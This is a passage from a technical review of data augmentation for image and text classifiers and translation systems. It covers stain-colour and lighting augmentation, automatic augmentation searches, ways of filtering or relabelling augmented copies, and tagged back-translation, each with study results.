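Mirroring and rotation each lowered the score of eight of the ten models. The losses were small, and all the models were tested on the same patients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies. Still, someone who knows X-rays would expect these transformations to lower scores. Adding noise, which resembles ordinary variation between recordings, made almost no difference on average.

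### Stain colours and signs of disease

Pathologists stain tissue so that cell nuclei look blue and the surrounding material pink. The exact shades differ between laboratories, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on them. In *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on slides from one Dutch hospital and tested them on nine datasets with different staining, almost all from other laboratories. The four tasks included finding tumour cells in lymph nodes and identifying dividing cells in breast tissue.

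These are the averages over the nine datasets for classifiers trained without any correction of the stain colours:

| Training images | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Flips and quarter turns only | 0.672 |
| Also scaling, distortion, noise, blur, brightness and contrast | 0.716 |
| All of these and small changes to each stain | 0.949 |
| All of these and large shifts in hue and saturation | 0.947 |
| Greyscale, with the changes in the second row | 0.939 |

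Adding colour changes produced most of the improvement, and it reduced performance on slides from the original hospital by less than 1% on average. The stain method separates the blue and pink dyes, alters each one and recombines them, which imitates what happens in a laboratory. Large hue shifts worked about as well, even though they can give tissue colours that these dyes never produce. The average greyscale result was only 0.01 below the best, although Tellez and colleagues call the greyscale results mediocre. For these tasks, most of the useful information seems to be in the tissue's structure.

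Colour matters more in some other medical images. Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked*, tested a method that gives a training picture the overall colours of another, randomly chosen one. It changes every pixel value x in the red, green and blue channels separately:

x′ = (x − μ) × σₛ/σ + μₛ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel in the original picture, and μₛ and σₛ are those of the other picture. Suppose the original has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the other picture has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 10. A pixel value of 120 then becomes 160.

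Researchers trained models with different shares of recoloured images and measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. In seven datasets, the test images came from a different source than the training images, such as a new hospital or microscope. In the other twelve, they came from the same source.

| Share of images recoloured | Seven shifted datasets | Twelve familiar datasets |
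|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.395 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.544 | 0.795 |
| 100% | 0.536 | 0.758 |

Recolouring 30% of the images greatly improved accuracy on shifted data without reducing it on familiar data. When the researchers recoloured every image, average accuracy on familiar data fell below its level without augmentation. On eight of the twelve familiar datasets, the score was more than 0.02 below that dataset's best setting, though not necessarily below its score without recolouring. Accuracy probably fell because models trained only on recoloured images can't learn what the original colours indicate.

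Doerrich and colleagues call the method safe because it preserves the shapes in a picture, but it can still remove meaning carried by colour. If redness fills most of a skin photograph, matching its colours to those of pale skin would remove the redness. The results for different kinds of image were consistent with this. Accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.93 on tissue from a new hospital, but by only 0.04 and 0.02 on the two skin datasets, and it fell from 0.22 to 0.21 on retinas. The retina result may have other causes, since every method did badly there.

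In the same study, random resized crops lowered accuracy from 0.31 to 0.16 on blood cells from a new source. The change in scale may explain the drop, because size helps to identify a white blood cell and these crops alter its apparent size. Crops can also cut off part of a cell, which may have contributed.

### Simulated and real lighting

Even a transformation based on measurements can leave out part of the process it imitates. In *Generalization Gap in Data Augmentation*, Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) photographed ten toy dogs under 15 combinations of light colour and brightness, and made a second, equally large set under a single light. The test photographs showed the same toys under continuously changing light.

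To simulate the other lights, they photographed a grey card under each one and multiplied every pixel in the single-light pictures, channel by channel, by

average value of the card in the new light / average value in the original light

They also tried ordinary colour jitter, adjusting its strength over 200 rounds. The table shows the average accuracy of six kinds of network:

| Training photographs | Average accuracy |
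|---|---|
| One real light | 33.0% |
| One real light, others simulated from the grey card | 88.6% |
| One real light, with tuned colour jitter | 89.3% |
| Fifteen real lights | 98.9% |

Both methods closed about 85% of the gap between training with one light and training with fifteen. Xiao and colleagues tuned the jitter on the test photographs, which inflated its score, but it still scored almost ten points below training with fifteen lights. One likely reason is that a single multiplier per colour channel changes the whole picture evenly, whereas real light also changes shadows and reflections. The experiment used only ten toys, so the gap could be larger or smaller with other objects.

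Colour jitter did as well as the grey-card method, even though it used no information about the actual lights. Knowing that lighting would vary evidently mattered more than reproducing each light accurately.

### What automatic searches choose

Automatic searches can find which transformations suit a dataset without expert judgement. In *AutoAugment* (2018), Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues had a program try combinations of 16 operations, train a small network with each and favour those that gave the highest validation accuracy.

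For the natural photographs in CIFAR-10, the program mostly chose colour operations, such as changes in brightness and contrast. It rarely chose shearing, which slants a picture, and almost never inverted the colours. For the house numbers in SVHN, it often chose inversion, shearing and rotation. Inversion fits house numbers because they come in many colours, so the contrast between a digit and its background matters more than the colours themselves. Shearing and rotation fit because people often photograph house numbers at an angle. Two later searches with different methods, *Faster AutoAugment* (2019) and *Learning Optimal Data Augmentation Policies via Bayesian Optimization for Image Classification Tasks* (2019), also favoured geometric operations for house numbers.

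Cutout, a popular transformation, raised one network's error from 13.2% to 32.5% when there were only 1,000 images of house numbers for training, whereas the searched policy lowered it to 8.2%. Cutout blanks out a patch of the image, which can hide the stroke that distinguishes an 8 from a 3. But on the full set of about 600,000 images, cutout lowered the error from 1.5% to 1.3%, so the type of image alone doesn't explain the harm. A network with many examples can probably learn to recognise a digit from whichever part remains visible.

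Searched policies can still be useful on other datasets. The policy found on ImageNet lowered the error on five collections of natural photographs, for instance from 6.4% to 5.2% on car models. The CIFAR-10 policy helped slightly on house numbers, but less than the policy found on that dataset. Randomly chosen policies averaged 3.1% error on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.6% for the searched policy. Cutout without a policy also gave 3.1%, so the random operations seem to have added nothing.

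### Specialist text

General synonym lists are risky for specialist text because a small difference in wording can change a diagnosis or a legal duty. Medical writing adds its own difficulties. Shrestha, Amgain and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Vision Language Pretraining*, note that it is full of abbreviations and varies in style. The following edits would look harmless to a general-purpose program:

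| Kind of text | Original | Edited | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug name | "started warfarin" | "started heparin" | Both prevent blood clots, but they are different drugs |
| Abbreviation | "history of MS" | "history of multiple sclerosis" | The writer may have meant mitral stenosis, a heart condition |
| Negation | "no sign of fracture" | "sign of fracture" | An absent finding becomes a present one |
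| Contract | "in consideration of £500" | "in thought of £500" | "Consideration" means something given in exchange |
| Legal duty | "the tenant shall pay" | "the tenant may pay" | A duty becomes a choice |
| Regional English | "the council tabled the motion" | "the council postponed the motion" | In British English, "tabled" means put forward for discussion |

Whether such an edit makes the label wrong depends on the task. Replacing one anti-clotting drug with another would hardly matter if the label were "cardiology", but it would if the model had to list a patient's medicines. A developer therefore needs to know both the vocabulary and the purpose of the label. Using a language model to rewrite dialect in standard English can also cause problems even if the label stays correct, because the classifier is trained on fewer examples of the wording that some users will write.

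Few studies seem to have measured these errors directly in medical or legal text. In another specialist field, shuffling the atoms in the crystal descriptions that Gruver and colleagues used lowered the share of structurally valid crystals by about three percentage points. Someone who knew only the chemistry would have judged that change safe. Predicting the harm also required knowing that the atoms were listed in a conventional order.

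### When expert judgement is wrong

Experts usually judge whether an altered example looks right, but a classifier may rely on different features. Inverting house numbers and giving the tissue slides impossible colours both produce images that look wrong, yet both transformations help. This agrees with broader evidence that unrealistic augmentation can improve accuracy.

Transformations that seem safe can also lower accuracy. Flips seem safe for tissue slides because tissue has no natural way up. In experiments by Doerrich and colleagues, random flips lowered accuracy from 0.61 to 0.49 when both the organ and the stain changed between training and testing, but raised it from 0.63 to 0.69 on tissue from a new hospital. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

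The radiologists who worked with Elgendi and colleagues advised against mirroring, shearing and stretching in one direction. They accepted shifts and considered rotations of up to 5 degrees realistic. The 90-degree combination did poorly, as their advice would suggest, but the best of the four combinations included mirroring. For the detector that did better without augmentation, the rotations tried were well within the range the radiologists accepted, although the enlargements may have been the problem.

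Domain knowledge can also be correct in general but irrelevant to a particular task. Mollaysa, Kalousis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Augment with Feature Side-information*, proposed checking it against the data. Their method starts from a list of features that experts consider similar, and moves an amount λ from feature i to a similar feature j:

x̂ = x − λeᵢ + λeⱼ

The vectors eᵢ and eⱼ each have a 1 in the position of their feature and zeros elsewhere. If the features are word counts, moving a count of 1 from "car" to "automobile" replaces a word with its synonym. A model trained only on real examples then evaluates the original and the copy, and the method discards the copy if the two outputs differ by more than a set limit. In experiments with unreliable similarity information, this check helped prevent bad copies from reducing accuracy. But a model with little training data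 may not have learned that a word matters, and the method would then accept a copy even if changing that word had made the label wrong.

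## How can harmful augmentation be detected and limited?

The surest way to detect harmful augmentation is to train the same model with and without it, then compare accuracy for each class and on out-of-distribution data. Faster checks can find many wrong labels before training starts. Developers can limit the harm by tuning the augmentation strength, discarding or relabelling doubtful augmented copies, or marking copies so that the model can distinguish them from originals. Filters can discard useful copies along with mislabelled ones, because both can be hard for the model.

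### Four checks, in order of cost

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Look at about 50 altered examples with their labels | Frequent wrong labels, missing objects, broken text | Rare errors, and traces people overlook, such as faint edges around pasted objects |
| Have people label a random batch again | The share of wrong labels | Copies that are correctly labelled but improbable or repetitive |
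| Run a cleanly trained model on augmented validation data | Large shifts, and the classes they affect most | Any benefit from training on the copies |
| Train with no, mild and strong augmentation | The effect on accuracy | The cause of the effect, and harm on kinds of data that nobody tests |

When looking at samples, it helps to include the strongest alterations the settings allow, because a small random selection may contain few of them.

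People who relabel a batch shouldn't see the recorded labels, which could influence them. The batch should also include unaltered examples, because people disagree with some of the original labels too. If they disagree with k of n labels, the estimated error rate is p = k/n, with an approximate 95% interval of

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

Suppose people label 200 altered and 200 unaltered examples, and disagree with 12 and 4 of the recorded labels. The rates are 6% ± 3.3 and 2% ± 1.9 percentage points. The difference, which estimates the errors that augmentation adds, is 4 points, with a margin of

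1.96 × √( 0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.02 × 0.98/200 ) ≈ 3.8 points

Augmentation could therefore be adding almost no wrong labels or nearly 8%. Batches of 800 would halve the margin. If people find no errors in a batch of n examples, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 examples. The calculation also assumes that the batch contains only one copy of each original. An overall rate of 6% can hide a serious problem in one class. With ten equally common classes, it could mean that 60% of one class is mislabelled.

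A model trained on clean data can be run on augmented data to measure affinity. A low score justifies a closer look at the transformation but, as the cutout example showed, is not enough reason to reject it.

### A fair training comparison

Models should be trained for the same number of steps under every augmentation setting, because otherwise any gain may come from extra training. Each setting also needs several runs with different random seeds to show how much accuracy varies by chance.

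Testing a new augmentation by itself is also worthwhile. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods at ten rates. Earlier studies had reported that such methods make models harder to mislead with tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image, but those studies had almost always combined the methods with ordinary flips and crops, at a single rate. Used alone, the methods made the models easier to mislead, and the rate made a large difference.

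Average accuracy can also hide losses on some kinds of test data. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, trained models on photographs from PACS and tested them on its three other styles of picture:

| Test pictures | No augmentation | RandAugment | RandAugment with parameter averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 54.4% | 49.1% | 57.0% |
| Cartoons | 42.7% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Sketches | 42.0% | 57.5% | 70.2% |
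| Average | 46.4% | 49.5% | 58.4% |

RandAugment raised average accuracy by three points but lowered accuracy on two of the three styles. Cho and Chunara suggest that different alterations of the same image push the model's parameters in opposite directions, so learning from one undoes some of what the model learned from another. They trained a model on handwritten digits rotated 45 degrees clockwise, then retrained it on digits rotated by a different angle. Accuracy on the first set fell to 92% when the angles differed by 30 degrees, and to 25% when they differed by 90. The effect is probably much weaker in ordinary augmentation, because it mixes transformations throughout training.

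Their remedy regularly averages the model's parameters with a copy saved earlier in training, but only for the 80% of parameters that have changed most since. This more than reversed the losses on art and cartoons.

### Searching for the right strength

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduced the search for a good augmentation to two numbers. N is how many transformations each image receives, and M is their shared strength. The program draws the transformations at random from a list of 14, and the developer tries a few values of N and M on validation data.

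RandAugment tested eight combinations of the number of transformations per image (N) and their strength (M) on CIFAR-100. One mild transformation (N = 1, M = 2) worked best for a small network, while two strong ones (N = 2, M = 14) worked best for a network with five times as many filters per layer. On ImageNet, RandAugment matched AutoAugment's 77.6% accuracy with ResNet-50 and beat it by 85.0% to 84.4% with a larger network. For object detection, AutoAugment's search took about 15,000 GPU hours, and RandAugment came within 0.3 points of AutoAugment's score after a search of only six settings.

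The best strength also rose with the number of training images, which is surprising because small datasets gain the most from augmentation. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that strong distortion leaves too little usable information when there are few images. A developer who tunes the strength on a small sample, or with a small model, may therefore set it too low for the final training run.

A single strength setting can't show that one transformation on the list is harmful. In CIFAR-10 experiments with random subsets of the list, adding rotation raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, while adding posterisation, which reduces the number of colour levels, lowered it by 0.3. Removing transformations one at a time would identify harmful ones.

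### Learning the range from the data

A model can also learn how far to transform its inputs while it trains. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, do this with a method called Augerino. For rotation, it draws each angle at random between −θ and θ, and adjusts the limit θ together with the network's parameters w. The loss for an image x is

L(θ, w) = E_ε[ ℓ( f_w(R_θε x), y ) ] − λθ²

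where ε is a random number between −1 and 1, and R_θε rotates the image by the angle θε. The last term rewards a wide range. While rotation leaves the classes distinct, widening the range hardly changes the training loss, so this reward pushes θ upwards. Once rotated images start to look like other classes, the loss rises sharply and stops it.

Three experiments tested whether the method finds a suitable range:

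- Digits at every angle, to be identified whatever their angle. The method learned to use all rotations, and accuracy was 98.9%.
- Two video-game characters, each upright or upside down, with up to 45 degrees of tilt. The label gave both the character and which way up it was. The method learned a limit of about 45 degrees.
- Photographs of faces, where the label was the angle of rotation. The range of rotations shrank almost to zero, since any further rotation would have made the label wrong.

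The gain on ordinary photographs is less clear. On CIFAR-10, Augerino reached 93.8% accuracy when it averaged predictions over four transformed copies of each training image, compared with 92.6% for standard flips and crops. With one copy it reached 92.2%, so the advantage seems to depend on the averaging. When predicting a molecular property, Augerino reduced the error from 52.7 to 38.3, but rotations and shifts chosen by people who knew the physics reduced it to 36.5.

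Benton and colleagues report that the weight λ hardly matters, but the form of the reward may matter more. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) describes a similar method that also learned the correct limit for the game characters, but failed to learn it when the researchers replaced its reward with Augerino's. Augerino also uses the same range for every class, so *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) proposes learning a separate range for each.

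A more basic weakness is that the training loss shows when an augmentation confuses classes, but not when it produces unlikely inputs. An upside-down mug doesn't look like any other object in a set of kitchenware photographs, so the loss would do little to limit the rotations Augerino learns, even if every mug in use stands upright.

### Rejecting extreme copies

Instead of setting one limit for the whole dataset, a program can decide separately for each copy. Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations*, make a mild and a strong version of each training image and keep the one with the higher reward:

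reward = (1 − λ) × (current model's loss) − λ × (teacher's loss)

The teacher is a moving average of the model's parameters over recent training steps, which makes it more stable than the current model. A good copy is therefore hard for the current model but still recognisable to the teacher. If λ = 0.5 and the mild version has a loss of 0.4 for the current model and 0.3 for the teacher, its reward is 0.05. A strong version with losses of 1.2 and 0.8 respectively has a reward of 0.2, so the program keeps it. If the teacher's loss on the strong version were 1.5, the reward would be −0.15 and the program would use the mild version.

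The researchers tested this on five image collections, each containing several styles or sources. They always held one source out of training to measure out-of-distribution accuracy, and measured in-distribution accuracy on unused images from the training sources. They used the same number of steps for every method and repeated each experiment three times.

| Augmentation | Out-of-distribution accuracy | In-distribution accuracy |
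|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 64.3% | 84.2% |
| TrivialAugment | 64.7% | 84.4% |
| AutoAugment | 64.9% | 83.9% |
| TrivialAugment with stronger changes | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Stronger changes with rejection | 65.2% | 84.5% |
| The same, with the teacher as the final model | 67.0% | 85.6% |

Among the methods without rejection, the two that did best out of distribution did worst in distribution, though the differences are under a point. Rejection recovered the in-distribution loss from the stronger changes without reducing the out-of-distribution gain. The much larger improvement in the last row may come mostly from averaging the parameters, which often helps by itself. The comparison doesn't include an averaged model without rejection.

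### When a filter removes the useful copies

A common way to filter augmented data is to train a classifier on the original examples and keep the copies with the lowest loss, or those whose recorded label matches the classifier's prediction. This removes many wrong labels, but it also removes correctly labelled copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is right about 80% of new examples, filtering by matching labels will discard about 20% of the correctly labelled ones, which may be the most useful for training. Either filter will also keep a mislabelled copy if the classifier makes the same mistake.

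Kesgin and Amasyali (2024), in *Iterative Mask Filling*, measured how strict such a filter should be. They made four copies of each training text in several ways, then kept the share with the lowest loss. These are the accuracies when they made the copies by swapping words:

| Copies added | New York Times topics | Other news topics | Financial sentiment | Twitter sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
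| None | 69.5% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 62.3% |
| One per text, unfiltered | 69.5% | 59.0% | 64.7% | 61.5% |
| Four per text, unfiltered | 69.9% | 60.1% | 64.7% | 61.5% |
| Lowest-loss 80% of the four | 72.8% | 62.1% | 66.1% | 61.9% |
| Lowest-loss 50% | 66.7% | 56.0% | 67.0% | 61.7% |
| Lowest-loss 25% | 68.8% | 56.4% | 66.7% | 61.6% |

Discarding the worst fifth of the augmented copies helped on all four datasets, but stricter filtering made accuracy on news lower than with no augmentation. Keeping only the lowest-loss quarter leaves as many copies as making one per text without filtering, so the two can be compared directly, and the filtered copies did worse on both news datasets. The same was true for insertion, deletion, synonym replacement and a method in which BERT replaces each word in turn.

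The filtered copies did two points better on financial sentiment. One word can reverse a sentiment, so the filter probably removed many wrongly labelled copies. A single word is less likely to change a news topic, so on news the filter may have mainly reduced variety. Many of the differences are within the variation between runs, which was up to four points on the news datasets.

Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *On-the-fly Denoising for Data Augmentation in Natural Language Understanding*, provide a more direct comparison. From 50 EDA copies of each text, one filter kept the three with low loss and another kept the three with high loss. The table shows BERT's average F1 score on five classification tasks:

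| Training data | About 100 originals | About 1,000 originals |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 61.2 | 74.0 |
| With three unfiltered copies | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| With three low-loss copies | 62.3 | 75.0 |
| With three high-loss copies | 63.4 | 75.1 |
| With three softly relabelled copies | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| With soft relabelling and a consistency penalty | 64.7 | 76.0 |

With about 100 originals, low-loss copies were no better than unfiltered ones, while high-loss copies gave a further gain of about one point. With 1,000 originals, neither filter made a noticeable difference. However, preferring high-loss copies only makes sense when most labels are correct. When the researchers deliberately reversed 30% of the copies' labels in an irony detection test, the high-loss filter scored 63.0 and the low-loss filter 63.3.

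### Relabelling instead of discarding

The last two rows of the table come from the method that Fang and colleagues propose, ODDA, which keeps every copy but replaces its label. It first trains a teacher on the original texts. The teacher then gives each copy a probability for every class:

q_c = exp(z_c/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here z_c is the teacher's score for class c, and a larger τ makes the probabilities more even. The teacher might label a negative review that has lost its "not" as 70% positive and 30% negative. A second model, the student, trains on the originals with their recorded labels and on the copies with the teacher's probabilities. A consistency penalty also raises the student's loss if its prediction changes when training switches off different parts of the network.

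With about 100 original examples, soft relabelling alone accounted for roughly half of the improvement over using unfiltered copies. The rest came from adding the consistency penalty, which helps against any kind of noise. Relabelling generated questions that had already passed a filter also raised accuracy on a test of common sense from 77.4% to 78.4%.

Reversing half the copies' labels lowered the score with unfiltered copies from 64.6 to 60.4 but left ODDA's at 65.5, because ODDA never uses the copies' recorded labels. It relies instead on the teacher, whose mistakes can pass to the student. Fang and colleagues didn't test natural-language inference, where a teacher may struggle to notice small changes in meaning. For that task, the hand corrections in the *FlipDA* study are better evidence that relabelling can help.

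### Filters for difficult generated images

A filter can look for copies that are both difficult and correct. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Informed Image Self-Augmentation for Multimodal Large Language Model Self-Improvement*, call their method FISA. It starts with a picture, a multiple-choice question and the correct answer. A model that accepts images and text writes a harder version of the scene, for instance by adding objects that resemble the one in question, and an image generator draws it. The method keeps the new picture only if it passes three checks:

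1. The model answers the question wrongly when given the new picture, so there is something to learn.
2. The model answers correctly from the written description alone, so the description still supports the answer.
3. At least one of 16 sampled answers to the new picture is correct, which suggests that the picture still shows what is needed.

The answer-sampling check raised the share of valid pictures from around 50% to above 65% for three models, as judged by GPT-5.4, so up to a third of the remaining pictures were still faulty. The check is lenient because a model guessing at random among four options would get at least one of 16 answers right 99% of the time.

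The alternatives were less consistent. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches a caption, helped slightly with one model and hardly at all with the others. Asking the model to judge the match directly worked best for one model but made the selection worse for another.

A stricter threshold usually raised the share of kept pictures that were valid, but it also made the filter discard many more valid pictures. For the model Qwen3-VL-2B, the filter kept less than half as many valid pictures when it required two correct answers instead of one. Jiang and colleagues chose the most lenient threshold because the pictures that a stricter one discards are probably the harder ones.

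Training on the selected pictures raised average accuracy on six tests by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Training on the same number of pictures generated without any attempt to make them harder raised accuracy less for two models and lowered it for the third. The comparison of filters measures only the validity of the selected pictures, so it doesn't show how much the remaining faulty ones harmed training.

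### Marking the copies

A developer can also keep every copy and tell the model which examples are copies. This idea comes from machine translation, where back-translation has a slightly different meaning. To train an English-to-German system, developers have another system translate genuine German sentences into English, then use the machine-written English as the input and the genuine German as the target.

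*Tagged Back-Translation* (Caswell, Chelba and Grangier, 2019) showed that adding noise to machine-written training inputs improved translation mainly by marking those inputs as artificial. Earlier work had found the same improvement but attributed it to the extra variety. Adding a special tag to the artificial inputs instead worked as well as noise for English–German and better for English–Romanian. Real sentences carry no tag when the system is in use, so it treats them like the genuine training examples.

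*Tagged Back-translation Revisited* (Marie, Rubino and Fujita, 2020) reports that systems trained on large amounts of unmarked back-translation can become much worse at translating text originally written in the source language, although they become better at translating text that is itself a translation. Marking the artificial inputs prevented the loss. Systems with little training data were much less vulnerable, but the researchers recommend always marking these inputs.

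The size of the original problem is disputed. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2020) reports that professional translators saw improvements on both original and translated text, while the automatic score BLEU improved clearly only on translated text. The harm may therefore be smaller than a fall in an automatic score suggests.

The benefit of marking also varies. In *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019), marking raised BLEU by 1.9 points over unmarked back-translation for English–German but made little difference for English–Vietnamese. Training on the artificial pairs first and the genuine ones afterwards did better for both language pairs, much as finishing training on clean images helps classifiers. *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (2020) found no significant gain from marking machine-written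 sentences when they were the targets instead of the inputs.

Classifiers could also be given a marker that separates original from augmented examples, since Shao and colleagues proved that the best methods sometimes need to know which examples are originals. But if developers augmented only some classes, the marker would predict the label, and the model could learn to rely on a signal that would not help it in use.
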